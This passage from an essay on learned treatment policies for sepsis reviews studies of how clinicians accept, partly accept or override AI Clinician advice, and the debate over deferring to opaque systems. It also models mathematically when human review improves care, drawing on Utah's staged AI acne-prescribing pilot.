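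The physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of cases. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, even though physicians stopped the unsafe ones far more often. Influence is the fraction of the gap between the planned and recommended doses that the physician closes, so the same value means a larger change when the advice is extreme. If a physician plans 0.10 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, an influence of 0.2 raises the dose to 0.11 when the recommendation is 0.15, but to 0.18 when it is 0.50.

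Vasopressor doses shifted more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, by an average of 0.08 compared with 0.01. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 millilitres an hour compared with 80 after safe advice. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most also tended to ask for a second opinion, which might have corrected some of these changes.

The formula is undefined when the advice matches the doctor's plan, and can give extreme values when the two are close. It also counts any change towards the advice as influence, including changes the doctor would have made anyway.

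Nagendran and colleagues avoided that last problem by comparing doctors who had seen advice with others who had not. They gave 86 intensive care doctors written cases and used real recommendations from the AI Clinician. Fluid doses differed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour between doctors who saw a recommendation and doctors who saw none, and vasopressor doses differed by 0.05. When doctors instead saw what their peers had prescribed for similar patients, the differences were 70 and 0.04, which were not statistically significant. These averages ignore direction, so they don't show whether doses moved closer to the advice.

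The advice also made doctors' doses more alike when the recommended dose was lower than usual practice, and more varied when it was higher. A system meant to standardise care could therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from real records. The researchers chose moments when the AI Clinician's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done in the same patient state. For both fluids and vasopressors, participants could start or increase the treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

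Participants matched the system's choices for both treatments 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% of the time when they did not. In two of the four cases, however, most of the senior physicians who saw no recommendation chose what the system would have recommended, so its advice in those cases did not depart from their own judgment.

In the recordings, seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either followed each recommendation completely or dismissed it, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the vasopressor but not the fluid dose, or agree with the whole plan but delay part of it. One physician had no real objection to norepinephrine but wanted to try fluid first and start the drug a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond.

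Following only part of a recommendation may well be sensible clinical judgement, but it creates a joint policy that nobody has evaluated. If a system recommends early norepinephrine with little fluid, and the doctor gives norepinephrine with plenty of fluid, the patient receives neither the doctor's usual care nor the learned policy, so an estimate of the learned policy's value does not apply. A trial of the system in use would measure the effects of the joint policy, but only for clinicians who adjust the system's advice in much the same way.

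Some objections concerned the system's design. Its four-hour steps were too long for clinicians who wanted to see how a patient responded within an hour or two. Its third fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eleven participants said they would gather information at the bedside that the system did not have, for example by raising the patient's legs to see whether more blood returning to the heart would help.

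Other objections would apply to any advice that departed from usual practice. Eight clinicians expected the system to follow treatment guidelines, and some lost confidence when it did not. Several experienced clinicians compared the advice with their own practice and assumed that the system reflected the habits of less skilled colleagues. That would be a fair criticism of behaviour cloning, but the AI Clinician also learned from patient outcomes.

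Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020), in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, had earlier looked for a way to measure how much disagreement clinicians would tolerate. They wrote that advice has to be similar enough to seem safe but different enough to improve care. They asked three consultants to give a dose and their uncertainty about it at points in the records of ten patients, then checked whether other doses fell within those ranges. The AI Clinician's vasopressor dose was outside all three consultants' ranges 23% of the time, compared with 3% for the dose the patient had received. For fluids, the figures were similar, at 10% and 13%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because only three consultants took part.

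### The effect of explanations

An explanation that gives clinicians a reason they can check might help them accept good advice they would not have given and reject bad advice. In the experiments on treatment, though, explanations mostly changed how clinicians felt about the advice.

Nagendran and colleagues showed some doctors the five patient features that had contributed most to the AI Clinician's classification of the patient. With these features added, the recommendation shifted doses about as much as it did alone. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Some commented that the listed features made little physiological sense. This is a problem for any system meant to find patterns doctors have missed, because the unfamiliarity that makes a pattern valuable may also make an accurate explanation of it unconvincing.

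In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, clinicians rated the system as more useful and more helpful to their confidence when it included a similar chart, but they agreed with it about as often. Explanations also tended to make cases seem harder, perhaps because clinicians spent effort working out why the system had focused on particular measurements.

Festor's group also tracked physicians' eyes during the simulation, with usable recordings from 19 of the 38. Each recommendation appeared with four explanations, including the predicted change in mortality and the most influential examples from the training data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, report that physicians fixated on the system's screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Almost all the extra attention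 went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Festor and colleagues also found no increase in attention to the patient's chart or monitor after an unsafe recommendation. The physicians seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already knew, rather than by investigating how the system chose it.

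An explanation may also make bad advice more persuasive. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians scored on average 0.357 without advice, 0.298 with bad advice and no explanation, and 0.262 when the bad advice came with a list of relevant features from the patient's history. Only the last score was significantly lower than the score without advice, but the study did not establish that the explanation caused the further drop.

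Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a more encouraging result. Convincing explanations of wrong diagnoses lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred more to wrong advice than experienced doctors did. Experience may protect doctors when they have seen many confirmed examples of a disease, but in sepsis even an experienced doctor rarely finds out whether a different dose would have saved a patient.

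### Acceptance in practice

Clinicians may be more cautious with real patients than in experiments. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, physicians compared radiotherapy plans produced by machine learning with plans made by people. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021) reports that they considered 89% of the machine-generated plans acceptable and preferred 72% of them to the human ones. According to Hospital Healthcare, the share of machine-generated plans they chose fell from 83% in simulation to 61% when the plans were for patients about to be treated.

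The researchers could not fully explain the fall. One of them, Purdie, said in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Clinical Research News, 2021) that when two plans were of comparable quality, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before. That is a reasonable way to choose between comparable plans, but it would also lead physicians to reject a better plan if they could not see that it was better.

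Override rates in routine care vary widely. Clinicians have overridden 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts from older systems based on fixed rules. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a machine learning system that issued alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 56.55% of these alerts, but accepting one sometimes only meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is much easier for a doctor than changing a treatment they believe in.

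In *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning*, a study of bloodstream infections, physicians' choices agreed with 79 of 90 recommendations, and treatment changed in 62 cases. Physicians in the insulin trial accepted nearly all the recommended doses. Doctors can independently check antibiotics with laboratory tests within days and insulin with glucose readings within hours, which may make unfamiliar advice easier to accept.

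An override rate alone does not show whether clinicians are using a system well. Suppose 60 of 100 recommendations would help patients and 40 would harm them. Clinicians who override 40 might have rejected every harmful one, or they might have rejected 40 helpful ones and followed all the harmful ones.

### Learning from patients' results

Clinicians might learn when to trust a system by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 people recruited online who said they were physicians. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

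In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Highly sensitive | Less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
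| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels influenced both what the physicians did and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, the physicians' own decisions made the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because fewer of the others received an effective drug. A physician would have had to compare the treated patients in each group to see that the label made no difference.

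In the second experiment, both groups recovered equally often. But the physicians treated so many "highly sensitive" patients that they typically saw only six or seven go without the drug, which left them little to compare with.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no reason to think the system was unvalidated, and are trained to follow established protocols. This defence is more convincing for their first few decisions than for their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results. The task was also much simpler than real practice, where doctors have medical knowledge and need it, because patients differ in many ways and their outcomes may take weeks to appear.

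### Subtle departures

None of these experiments shows whether clinicians can tell a helpful departure from a harmful one when both are within ordinary practice. The unsafe doses in the simulation were extreme. The AI Clinician's recommendations were often subtler, but nobody knows which would have helped. The antidepressant study measured agreement with specialists, so it could not show whether any advice was better than theirs.

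Clinicians may not be able to reliably tell good advice from bad when it differs from their own plan. Suppose the doctor in the opening case plans to give 500 millilitres of fluid, and one system recommends 300 while another recommends 700. If the doctor judges advice by its distance from the plan, both recommendations look equally acceptable. If the doctor also believes that giving too much fluid is safer than giving too little, 700 will look better, even if 300 would be better for the patient.

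Clinicians are better placed to catch advice that fails to account for something they can see at the bedside than to recognise advice that improves on what they know. A doctor who finds fluid in a patient's lungs will know to reject a recommendation that is wrong because it doesn't account for the fluid. But if a recommendation is right because of a pattern across thousands of patients that no doctor has noticed, nothing at the bedside will confirm it.

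Doctors would learn only slowly from experience which of the system's departures to trust. If one kind of departure lowered mortality from 20% to 18% and another raised it to 22%, a doctor would expect 18 deaths in 100 comparable patients with the first and 22 in 100 with the second. But about one time in five, the harmful kind would have fewer deaths by chance. Few doctors would see that many comparable patients or keep such a count, and even ARISE FLUIDS had too few patients to detect a difference this small reliably.

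Researchers could test clinicians' judgement more directly just before a large trial reports its results. They could describe patients like those in the trial, recommend each of the trial's treatments, and record which recommendations clinicians accept. If the trial then found a clear difference between the treatments, the researchers could check whether the clinicians had favoured the better one. This would test only their judgement of what works on average, but it would compare that judgement with patients' outcomes instead of other clinicians' opinions.

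## When deferring to a system that disagrees is justified

Even if a learned policy gives better results on average than the clinicians it advises, it will recommend worse treatment for some patients than their doctors would have chosen, and nothing on the screen shows which patients those are. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". They want clinicians to think critically about whether each recommendation is reasonable, to separate new and better advice from harmful advice.

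That is a good way to catch doses any doctor would recognise as dangerous. It helps less in the opening case, where the doctor's own judgement still favours fluid. That doctor can keep to the plan or defer, which means following the system's recommendation because of its record.

Some writers on medical AI hold that a good enough track record justifies deference. Others argue that doctors also need reasons they can assess and share with patients. More cautious writers would use learned policies only to suggest what trials should test, not to guide patient care.

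### A good record without an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors need not reject a system merely because nobody can explain its output. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that researchers still cannot explain why lithium steadies mood. In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) thinks doctors should avoid relying in any straightforward way on systems whose output nobody can explain, but regards London's point as the best objection to that view.

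Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They describe London as the figurehead of the side that puts accuracy first. London argues that medicine understands the causes of disease too poorly for a plausible explanation to be a good test of a treatment. For example, doctors long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this theory was false.

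*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) describes what makes a good record. Under its "computational reliabilism", a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that a process is reliable includes checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results hold when the model is changed, its past successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts. Understanding how the algorithm works can add to this evidence but cannot replace it. A program that explains a black box, for example by highlighting the features that mattered most, is another algorithm whose accuracy someone has to establish.

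The AI Clinician would not pass this test, because it has no history of use on patients and experts dispute its validation. The test will be harder for treatment policies in general than for diagnostic systems. A program that detects skin cancer builds up a record as biopsies confirm or contradict it, but when a program recommends less fluid, nobody sees how the same patient would have done with more.

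Durán and Jongsma also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. In their example, an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both doctors are trying to be safe, and both can believe the algorithm. A treatment policy hides this choice because its output is already an action and its designers have decided how to weigh the risks.

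### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Comparing a learned policy to a drug such as lithium assumes that the policy has been tested as thoroughly as the drug. Lithium has been tested in randomised trials, but few learned policies have. Doctors who held both to the same standard would decline to follow most current learned policies.

Even a successful trial of a policy would be weak evidence for any single departure from usual practice, though it would support using the policy as a whole. In a drug trial with 2,000 people in the treatment group, doctors offer all of them the same drug. If a policy instead guides the care of 2,000 patients and departs from usual practice for 400 of them, in 40 different ways, then on average only 10 patients receive each kind of departure. Some departures may also be opposites, such as more fluid for one patient and less for another. Drugs also help some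 patients more than others, so the difference between the two trials is one of degree, but it is large.

A policy's performance can also change from place to place, a point Grote (2023) makes in *The Allure of Simplicity* when contrasting machine learning with drugs. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed ophthalmologists during training, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Treatment policies can fail in other ways too. If a hospital measures lactate less often, the same patient may fall into a different recorded state and get a different recommendation. A hospital that already restricts fluid has little to gain from a policy whose main advantage was restricting it. Zhao adds that a policy changes which states patients reach, so it can lead them into states where its predictions are unreliable.

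Blackman and Veerapen reply that these are questions about training data and testing, which developers can disclose without explaining individual outputs. Chan would hesitate to prescribe lithium to a patient whose age or ethnicity was rare in the trials, and Blackman and Veerapen point out that a doctor can compare a patient with a system's training data in the same way.

A patient's similarity to the training population in age and ethnicity matters, but it is not enough to justify trusting a treatment policy. A patient could resemble that population in every demographic respect and still receive one of the rarely tried combinations that Ji and colleagues found among the AI Clinician's recommendations. The doctor would also need to know how many similar patients had received the recommended treatment, how they fared and whether any trial had tested it, none of which requires understanding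 the algorithm.

### Reasons a doctor can assess and share

Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if a system is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than any human expert, doctors have an obligation to follow it, other things being equal, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of a scan. But they are concerned about what the doctor can then tell the patient.

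Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient, Mary, with an aggressive breast cancer. A highly accurate system ranks surgery to remove both breasts well above hormonal treatment, which Mary would strongly prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of both treatments but can't explain why the system rates surgery so much higher. They conclude that Mary cannot make a properly informed decision.

They do not think the comparison with drugs answers this. Even when nobody knows how a drug works, the doctor can find out who took part in the trials and how researchers measured its effect. A neural network might rely on some mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, which would mean nothing to the doctor even if someone could extract it.

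Blackman and Veerapen consider this a double standard. They cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, and those patients still consent to treatment. Several papers in their review argue that consent requires understanding risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly expects rigorous validation to provide much of the explanation that patients and physicians need.

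If a trial had tested the system that advised Mary, her doctor could tell her how many women relapsed when treatment followed its advice and how many relapsed when it didn't. That would be a good reason to take the advice seriously. She still would not know whether she resembled the women who benefited, which is a large part of what she means by asking "why me?" Bjerring and Busch are right that she lacks something important, but knowing the mechanism might not supply it either, because a doctor can know exactly how a hormonal drug works without knowing whether it will work for Mary.

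A system's reasons could also help settle disagreements. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review calls a conflict between an unexplained output and a physician's diagnosis "rationally irresolvable", and another argues that an explanation would show which of them was wrong. Blackman and Veerapen compare the output to a clinical guideline. Doctors consult guidelines without being bound by them, even though about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. But guidelines usually state how strong their evidence is, while a system that displays only a dose does not. The doctor in the opening case can read that the guideline's advice on further fluid has low certainty and weigh it accordingly.

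In the experiments on treatment, the explanations listed influential features or predicted benefits and did little to help clinicians judge advice. A simpler explanation, such as a list of the information the system lacks, might help more. If a doctor has just heard fluid in a patient's lungs and the screen shows that the system has no record of lung examinations, the doctor has a specific reason to discount advice to give more fluid.

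Blackman and Veerapen also argue mathematically against requiring explanations. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best one overall. That is correct, but developers have to find a good algorithm using limited data. A larger set contains more policies that look excellent by luck, as random treatment did when it scored highest in Matsson and colleagues' sepsis analysis. Restricting the search to simple policies may therefore lead to a better choice, even though it rules out some policies that are actually better.

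Patient outcomes also depend on how clinicians use the system. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret. Suppose an opaque system would cut mortality by three percentage points if doctors always followed it, but they follow it for 30% of patients. An interpretable system would cut mortality by two points if always followed, and doctors follow it for 70%. If the benefit is the same for every patient, the opaque system lowers mortality by 0.9 points and the interpretable one by 1.4. This argument supports systems that clinicians will use, so the case for interpretable ones depends on evidence that clinicians use them more.

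### The average and the broken leg

A policy's average advantage cannot show whether the policy is right about a particular patient. Suppose the system and the doctors agree about 800 of 1,000 patients. Under the doctors' plans, mortality among the other 200 would be 20%. Following the system lowers mortality to 12% for 150 of these patients but raises it to 30% for the other 50. If the doctors always follow the system, 33 of the 200 die instead of 40. A large enough trial would correctly find the system superior, even though following it is harmful in a quarter of the cases where it disagrees with the doctors.

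A doctor who cannot tell the two groups apart should follow the system every time, because expected mortality is then 16.5% instead of 20%. The average stops being the best guide to a single case once the doctor knows something that makes the patient likely to be one of the 50.

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest kind of exception in 1954. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema this evening, but an observer has just learned that the professor has a broken leg. The observer should ignore the formula because the injury is known for certain, the formula does not include it, and its effect on the outing is large and obvious.

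A clinician also has good reason not to defer when the system recommends more fluid but has no record that the patient has fluid in the lungs. A general impression that the patient needs fluid is a much weaker reason to override the system, because it may come from the same blood pressure and heart rate that the system already uses, or from the habit that the policy was meant to correct.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who could adjust a formula's predictions identified too many exceptions and made more wrong changes than right ones. In the ear disease study, clinicians who rejected the system's diagnosis were also usually wrong. In these tasks, though, the formula or program often had most of the relevant information. Intensive care doctors can examine the patient and talk to the family, so they may find more real exceptions.

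In the example with 200 departures, rejecting harmful advice lowers a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, while rejecting helpful advice raises it by eight. Overriding the system therefore saves lives only if the doctor has a reason good enough that more than 8/18, or 44%, of the patients singled out are ones the system would harm. Only 25% of the departures are harmful, so overriding at random would cause more deaths.

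### When the patient wants something else

The treatment that extends life the most may not be the right one for the patient. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that medical AI could bring back paternalism if its designers' values determined which treatment it ranked first. Durán and Jongsma discuss a version of this argument in which a system ranks treatments by how far they extend life, while the patient cares more about avoiding suffering.

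Suppose that 70% of patients survive with treatment X, but 40% of the survivors need long-term dialysis. With treatment Y, 65% survive and 10% of them need dialysis. A policy that maximises survival recommends X. A patient who considers life on dialysis half as good as life without it would value the two options at

X: 0.7 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.56

Y: 0.65 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.62.

Anyone who values life on dialysis at less than about 77% of life without it should prefer Y. A trial confirming X's survival advantage would not change this, because the disagreement is about the goal of treatment.

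Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem comes from offering only one option, not from opacity. They suggest that systems rank several suitable treatments and describe their risks and side effects, and that doctors discuss the options with the patient. Bjerring and Busch likewise accept that a patient's values can outweigh the doctor's obligation to follow the system.

A list solves the problem only if it includes the option the patient wants. With a 5% margin, the method of Tang and colleagues would exclude Y, because 65% is about 7% below 70%. The policy may also keep recommending treatments to maximise survival after the patient has chosen a different goal. Zhao advises against representing absolute exclusions, such as a patient's refusal of dialysis, only as large penalties in the reward, because other rewards can outweigh them during optimisation. Patients in septic shock are often too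 ill to express a preference, so doctors may have to learn it from relatives, and a policy trained only on survival cannot use this information.

### Policies as a source of hypotheses

On the most cautious view, doctors should treat a learned policy's departures from clinicians' decisions as research ideas and not act on them until a trial has tested them. Zhao describes retrospective work as useful for finding promising patterns and ruling out policies with poor support, but treats a high score on old records as an early result rather than a clinical improvement.

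In the diuretic study by Lee and colleagues, the policy's main departure from clinicians' practice concerned patients who tended to have both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. Researchers could test this disagreement by describing such patients in ordinary clinical terms and randomising them to receive a loop diuretic or not. If the drug helped, any doctor could apply the finding and explain it to patients without using the software or deferring to the policy.

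This is harder to do when a policy's advantage depends on combining many features, as the OVISS rule's would. A trial would have to test the whole policy. If the policy performed better, doctors would have the kind of record that both London, and Durán and Jongsma, ask for, and it would be strange to keep treating the policy as a mere hypothesis.

If a policy would save two lives per 100 patients, waiting for a trial also means that some patients die who could have been saved. But before the trial, doctors do not know that the policy has this effect. Giving vasopressin earlier also looked promising in the records before VASSPR found no significant benefit. Where guidelines support either of two approaches, a trial does not deny patients a treatment that doctors know to be better. The cautious view is therefore right for current sepsis policies, but only until there is better evidence.

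### The evidence ladder

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy in six steps. Higher steps depend on lower ones but do not replace them. The table applies the steps to the OVISS rule's advice to start vasopressin in a patient whose doctor would rather wait.

| Step | Question | Evidence for the OVISS advice |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem make clinical sense? | Clear decision, but the reward credits blood pressure and lower norepinephrine doses as well as survival |
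| Identification | Can the records support a fair comparison? | Thousands received the drug, but control of the infection's source is unrecorded |
| Estimation | Does the policy appear to do better? | Yes, in the outside hospitals |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive reasonable changes? | No: the link with survival lost significance with two-hour steps |
| Prospective study | Does it help patients in practice? | No trial of the rule itself |
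| Lifecycle | Does any benefit last after launch? | None, since the rule is not in routine use |

The rule has a favourable estimate but does poorly on stress testing, so a doctor who sees no other reason for vasopressin is not justified in starting it just because the rule recommends it. A doctor who was already undecided loses little by following the advice, since VASSPR found similar mortality with earlier and later starts.

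After testing a system on old records and before starting a full trial, developers can run it silently on live data, without showing its recommendations to clinicians. This can reveal missing measurements and absurd doses before they affect anyone. It cannot show that patients would do better when the system disagrees with their doctors, because they still receive the treatment their doctors chose.

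How far up the ladder a policy must go depends on what a mistake would cost. If a departure lowers a patient's risk of death by *G* when it is right and raises it by *L* when it is wrong, following it is worthwhile only if the probability *p* that it is right satisfies

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If following the system could gain two percentage points or lose two, the probability *p* that it is right has to exceed 50%. If the possible loss is eight points, *p* has to exceed 80%. But if staff would notice the mistake in time to prevent three-quarters of that harm, the loss falls to two points and the threshold to 50%. A modest change in insulin therefore needs less evidence than an operation, because a glucose reading can reveal a mistake within hours.

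The size of a departure matters partly because larger doses can do more harm, and partly because large departures make *p* harder to estimate. Zhao treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the proposed treatment is untested. A change from 500 to 400 millilitres of fluid probably has many precedents, while withholding fluid altogether from similar patients may have almost none. A high estimate of *p* is also unreliable if it comes from records that share one bias, so large departures need randomised evidence about that kind of departure, not just a good average result for the whole policy.

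In the opening case, both plans are within accepted practice, and the doctor can reassess the patient within the hour. The doctor does not have to defer to the system on the evidence available. But if the doctor has no specific reason to think the recommended doses are wrong for this patient, it would not be reckless to try them and watch how she responds.

Stopping life support is at the other extreme, because a mistake would be fatal. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), a paper on decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment, notes that disputes with families often arise because the reasons are unclear, including whether doctors believe treatment cannot work or are rationing it. The paper considers whether greater accuracy could make up for an opaque recommendation. It might for a prognosis, which is one input to the decision, but it could not for the decision itself.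 The family needs to be able to challenge the judgement that the remaining life is not worth prolonging, and a record of accurate predictions does not justify that judgement.

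## What human oversight adds, costs and requires

A clinician who reviews a system's recommendations can stop harmful departures from usual practice before they reach a patient, but will also stop some helpful ones. Whether review improves care depends on how common the harmful departures are and how well the reviewer recognises them.

### When review helps

The figures here are illustrative, not an estimate for any real system. Suppose a good departure from the clinician's plan gains the patient 1 unit of benefit, and a bad one loses 3. Reviewers stop 83% of bad departures and 29% of good ones, the rates at which physicians in the simulation by Festor and colleagues stopped unsafe and safe recommendations. A stopped departure counts as zero because the patient gets the clinician's plan.

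| Every 100 departures | Total without review | Total with review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | 80 − 60 = 20 | 56.8 − 10.2 = 46.6 |
| 98 good, 2 bad | 98 − 6 = 92 | 69.6 − 1.0 = 68.6 |

With 20 bad departures, review more than doubles the total. With only two, it prevents about 5 units of harm but loses about 28 units of benefit.

The point where review starts to pay follows from comparing those two amounts. Let *b* be the share of departures that are bad, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one. If reviewers stop a fraction *s*_good of the good departures and *s*_bad of the bad ones, review helps when

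*b* × *s*_bad × *L* > (1 − *b*) × *s*_good × *G*,

which is the same as

*b* > *s*_good*G* / (*s*_good*G* + *s*_bad*L*).

With the figures above, the threshold is 0.29 / (0.29 + 2.49), or about 10%. There is also an upper limit, which is 58% here. If *b* exceeds it, enough bad departures get past the reviewer that the hospital would do better without the system.

Both thresholds move if the errors are subtle and reviewers catch fewer of them:

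| Bad departures caught | Review beats no review if more than this share is bad | A reviewed system beats no system if less than this share is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 16% | 32% |
| 29% | 25% | 25% |

In the bottom row, reviewers stop good and bad departures at the same rate, so their choices are no better than random. Such review helps only when more than a quarter of departures are bad, which is also when the departures do more harm than good overall. A hospital with reviewers like these should either let the system act without review or switch it off.

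The same quantities give the value of the joint policy. If the system departs from the clinicians in a fraction *d* of decisions, then

*V*(joint) = *V*(clinicians) + *d* × [(1 − *b*)(1 − *s*_good)*G* − *b*(1 − *s*_bad)*L*].

The formula leaves out reviewers' time and the many cases in which a clinician accepts only part of a recommendation. The two stopping rates are also uncertain, and 83% is probably too high for errors less obvious than the extreme doses in the simulation.

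Nobody knows *b* for any sepsis policy. On these figures, developers would have to show that fewer than one departure in ten is harmful to justify removing review, and the trials so far are far from showing that.

### Five ways to arrange review

Running a system silently alongside normal care, without showing clinicians its recommendations, exposes gross errors. It also shows how often the recommendations differ from clinicians' decisions, and therefore how much work review would create. If experts check 300 silent recommendations and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous recommendations is probably below 1%. Silent running can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice, and experts reviewing a subtle difference can't tell any better than the treating doctor whether the recommendation would have helped.

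A hospital could ask for the clinician's plan before revealing the recommendation, as Festor's group did, and then show the recommendation only when it differed from the plan. This would record every disagreement between the two, which the insulin trial of Ying and colleagues did not do. It would not by itself stop a doctor from accepting a bad dose, and it takes time. With 20 patients and a decision every four hours, one minute per entry adds up to two hours a day. Doctors in a hurry may also enter a plan they have barely considered.

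Fixed limits can stop software from recommending more than a set dose, or any dose for a patient with a recorded contraindication. Zhao argues that such limits on individual actions may be necessary when a rare violation is severe, because a policy can respect a limit on average harm and still badly injure one patient. Fixed limits work equally well at any hour. However, they miss any error within the permitted range, such as giving half a litre of fluid to a patient who has fluid in the lungs that nobody has recorded. They also block extreme doses for the occasional patient who needs one.

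Limits also change what is left for human reviewers to catch. Suppose that 15 of the 20 bad departures in the first example are extreme and five are subtle, and that reviewers catch 94% of the extreme ones and half of the subtle ones, or 83% overall, as before. If a dose limit blocks all 15 extreme departures and no good ones, the total without human review is 80 − (5 × 3) = 65. Adding reviewers lowers it to about 49, because they now catch only two or three bad departures and still stop 23 good ones. Real limits will be less precise, but a hospital that adds them should not assume that human review is still as useful as before.

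*Second opinions for large departures.* In the simulation, junior physicians asked for help far more often than senior ones did. A rule that requires a second opinion whenever a recommendation is far from the clinician's plan would not depend on who feels the need to ask. The hospital also has to decide what happens when the two clinicians disagree. The table uses the first example again, with 80 good and 20 bad departures and two reviewers who judge independently:

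| Who can stop a departure | Total if a bad departure loses 3 | Total if a bad departure loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | −120 |
| A single reviewer | 47 | 23 |
| Either of two reviewers | 39 | 35 |
| Two reviewers who both object | 55 | 11 |

Requiring two objections to block a departure is better when a mistake would be moderately harmful, because single reviewers stop so many good departures, but one objection should be enough when a mistake would be very harmful. Two doctors from the same unit will share many habits, so a second opinion will change less in practice than it does in the table.

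A physician who reviews decisions a week later can find repeated errors and protect future patients, but can protect the patients already treated only if the harm is slow or reversible. Delayed review suits skin creams and some long-term medicines. In septic shock, the patient may have died before the review, and a reviewer who knows about the death may mistake a reasonable dose for an error.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

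Utah has combined several of these arrangements and is loosening them in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on 5 October that the state had approved Nolla Health's system to write initial prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions about their health and scan their faces with an app, which scores the acne and selects a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the system can choose from only eight topical medicines. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes, among others, people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

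| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | The system prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

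ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for moving to the next stage, which include 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds the condition that the system must catch every "hard stop", meaning a patient who does not qualify for the drug and should go straight to a physician.

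The staging suits this treatment because a physician who finds a poor choice a week later can usually correct it. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The numbers of patients would be too small for a more dangerous drug. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could be as high as 0.6%.

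The final stage is good at finding common errors but slow to find rare ones. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong in a way that causes no complaint. A 10% sample has about a 63% chance of including at least one of these errors. With 200 prescriptions a month, the chance falls to 18%.

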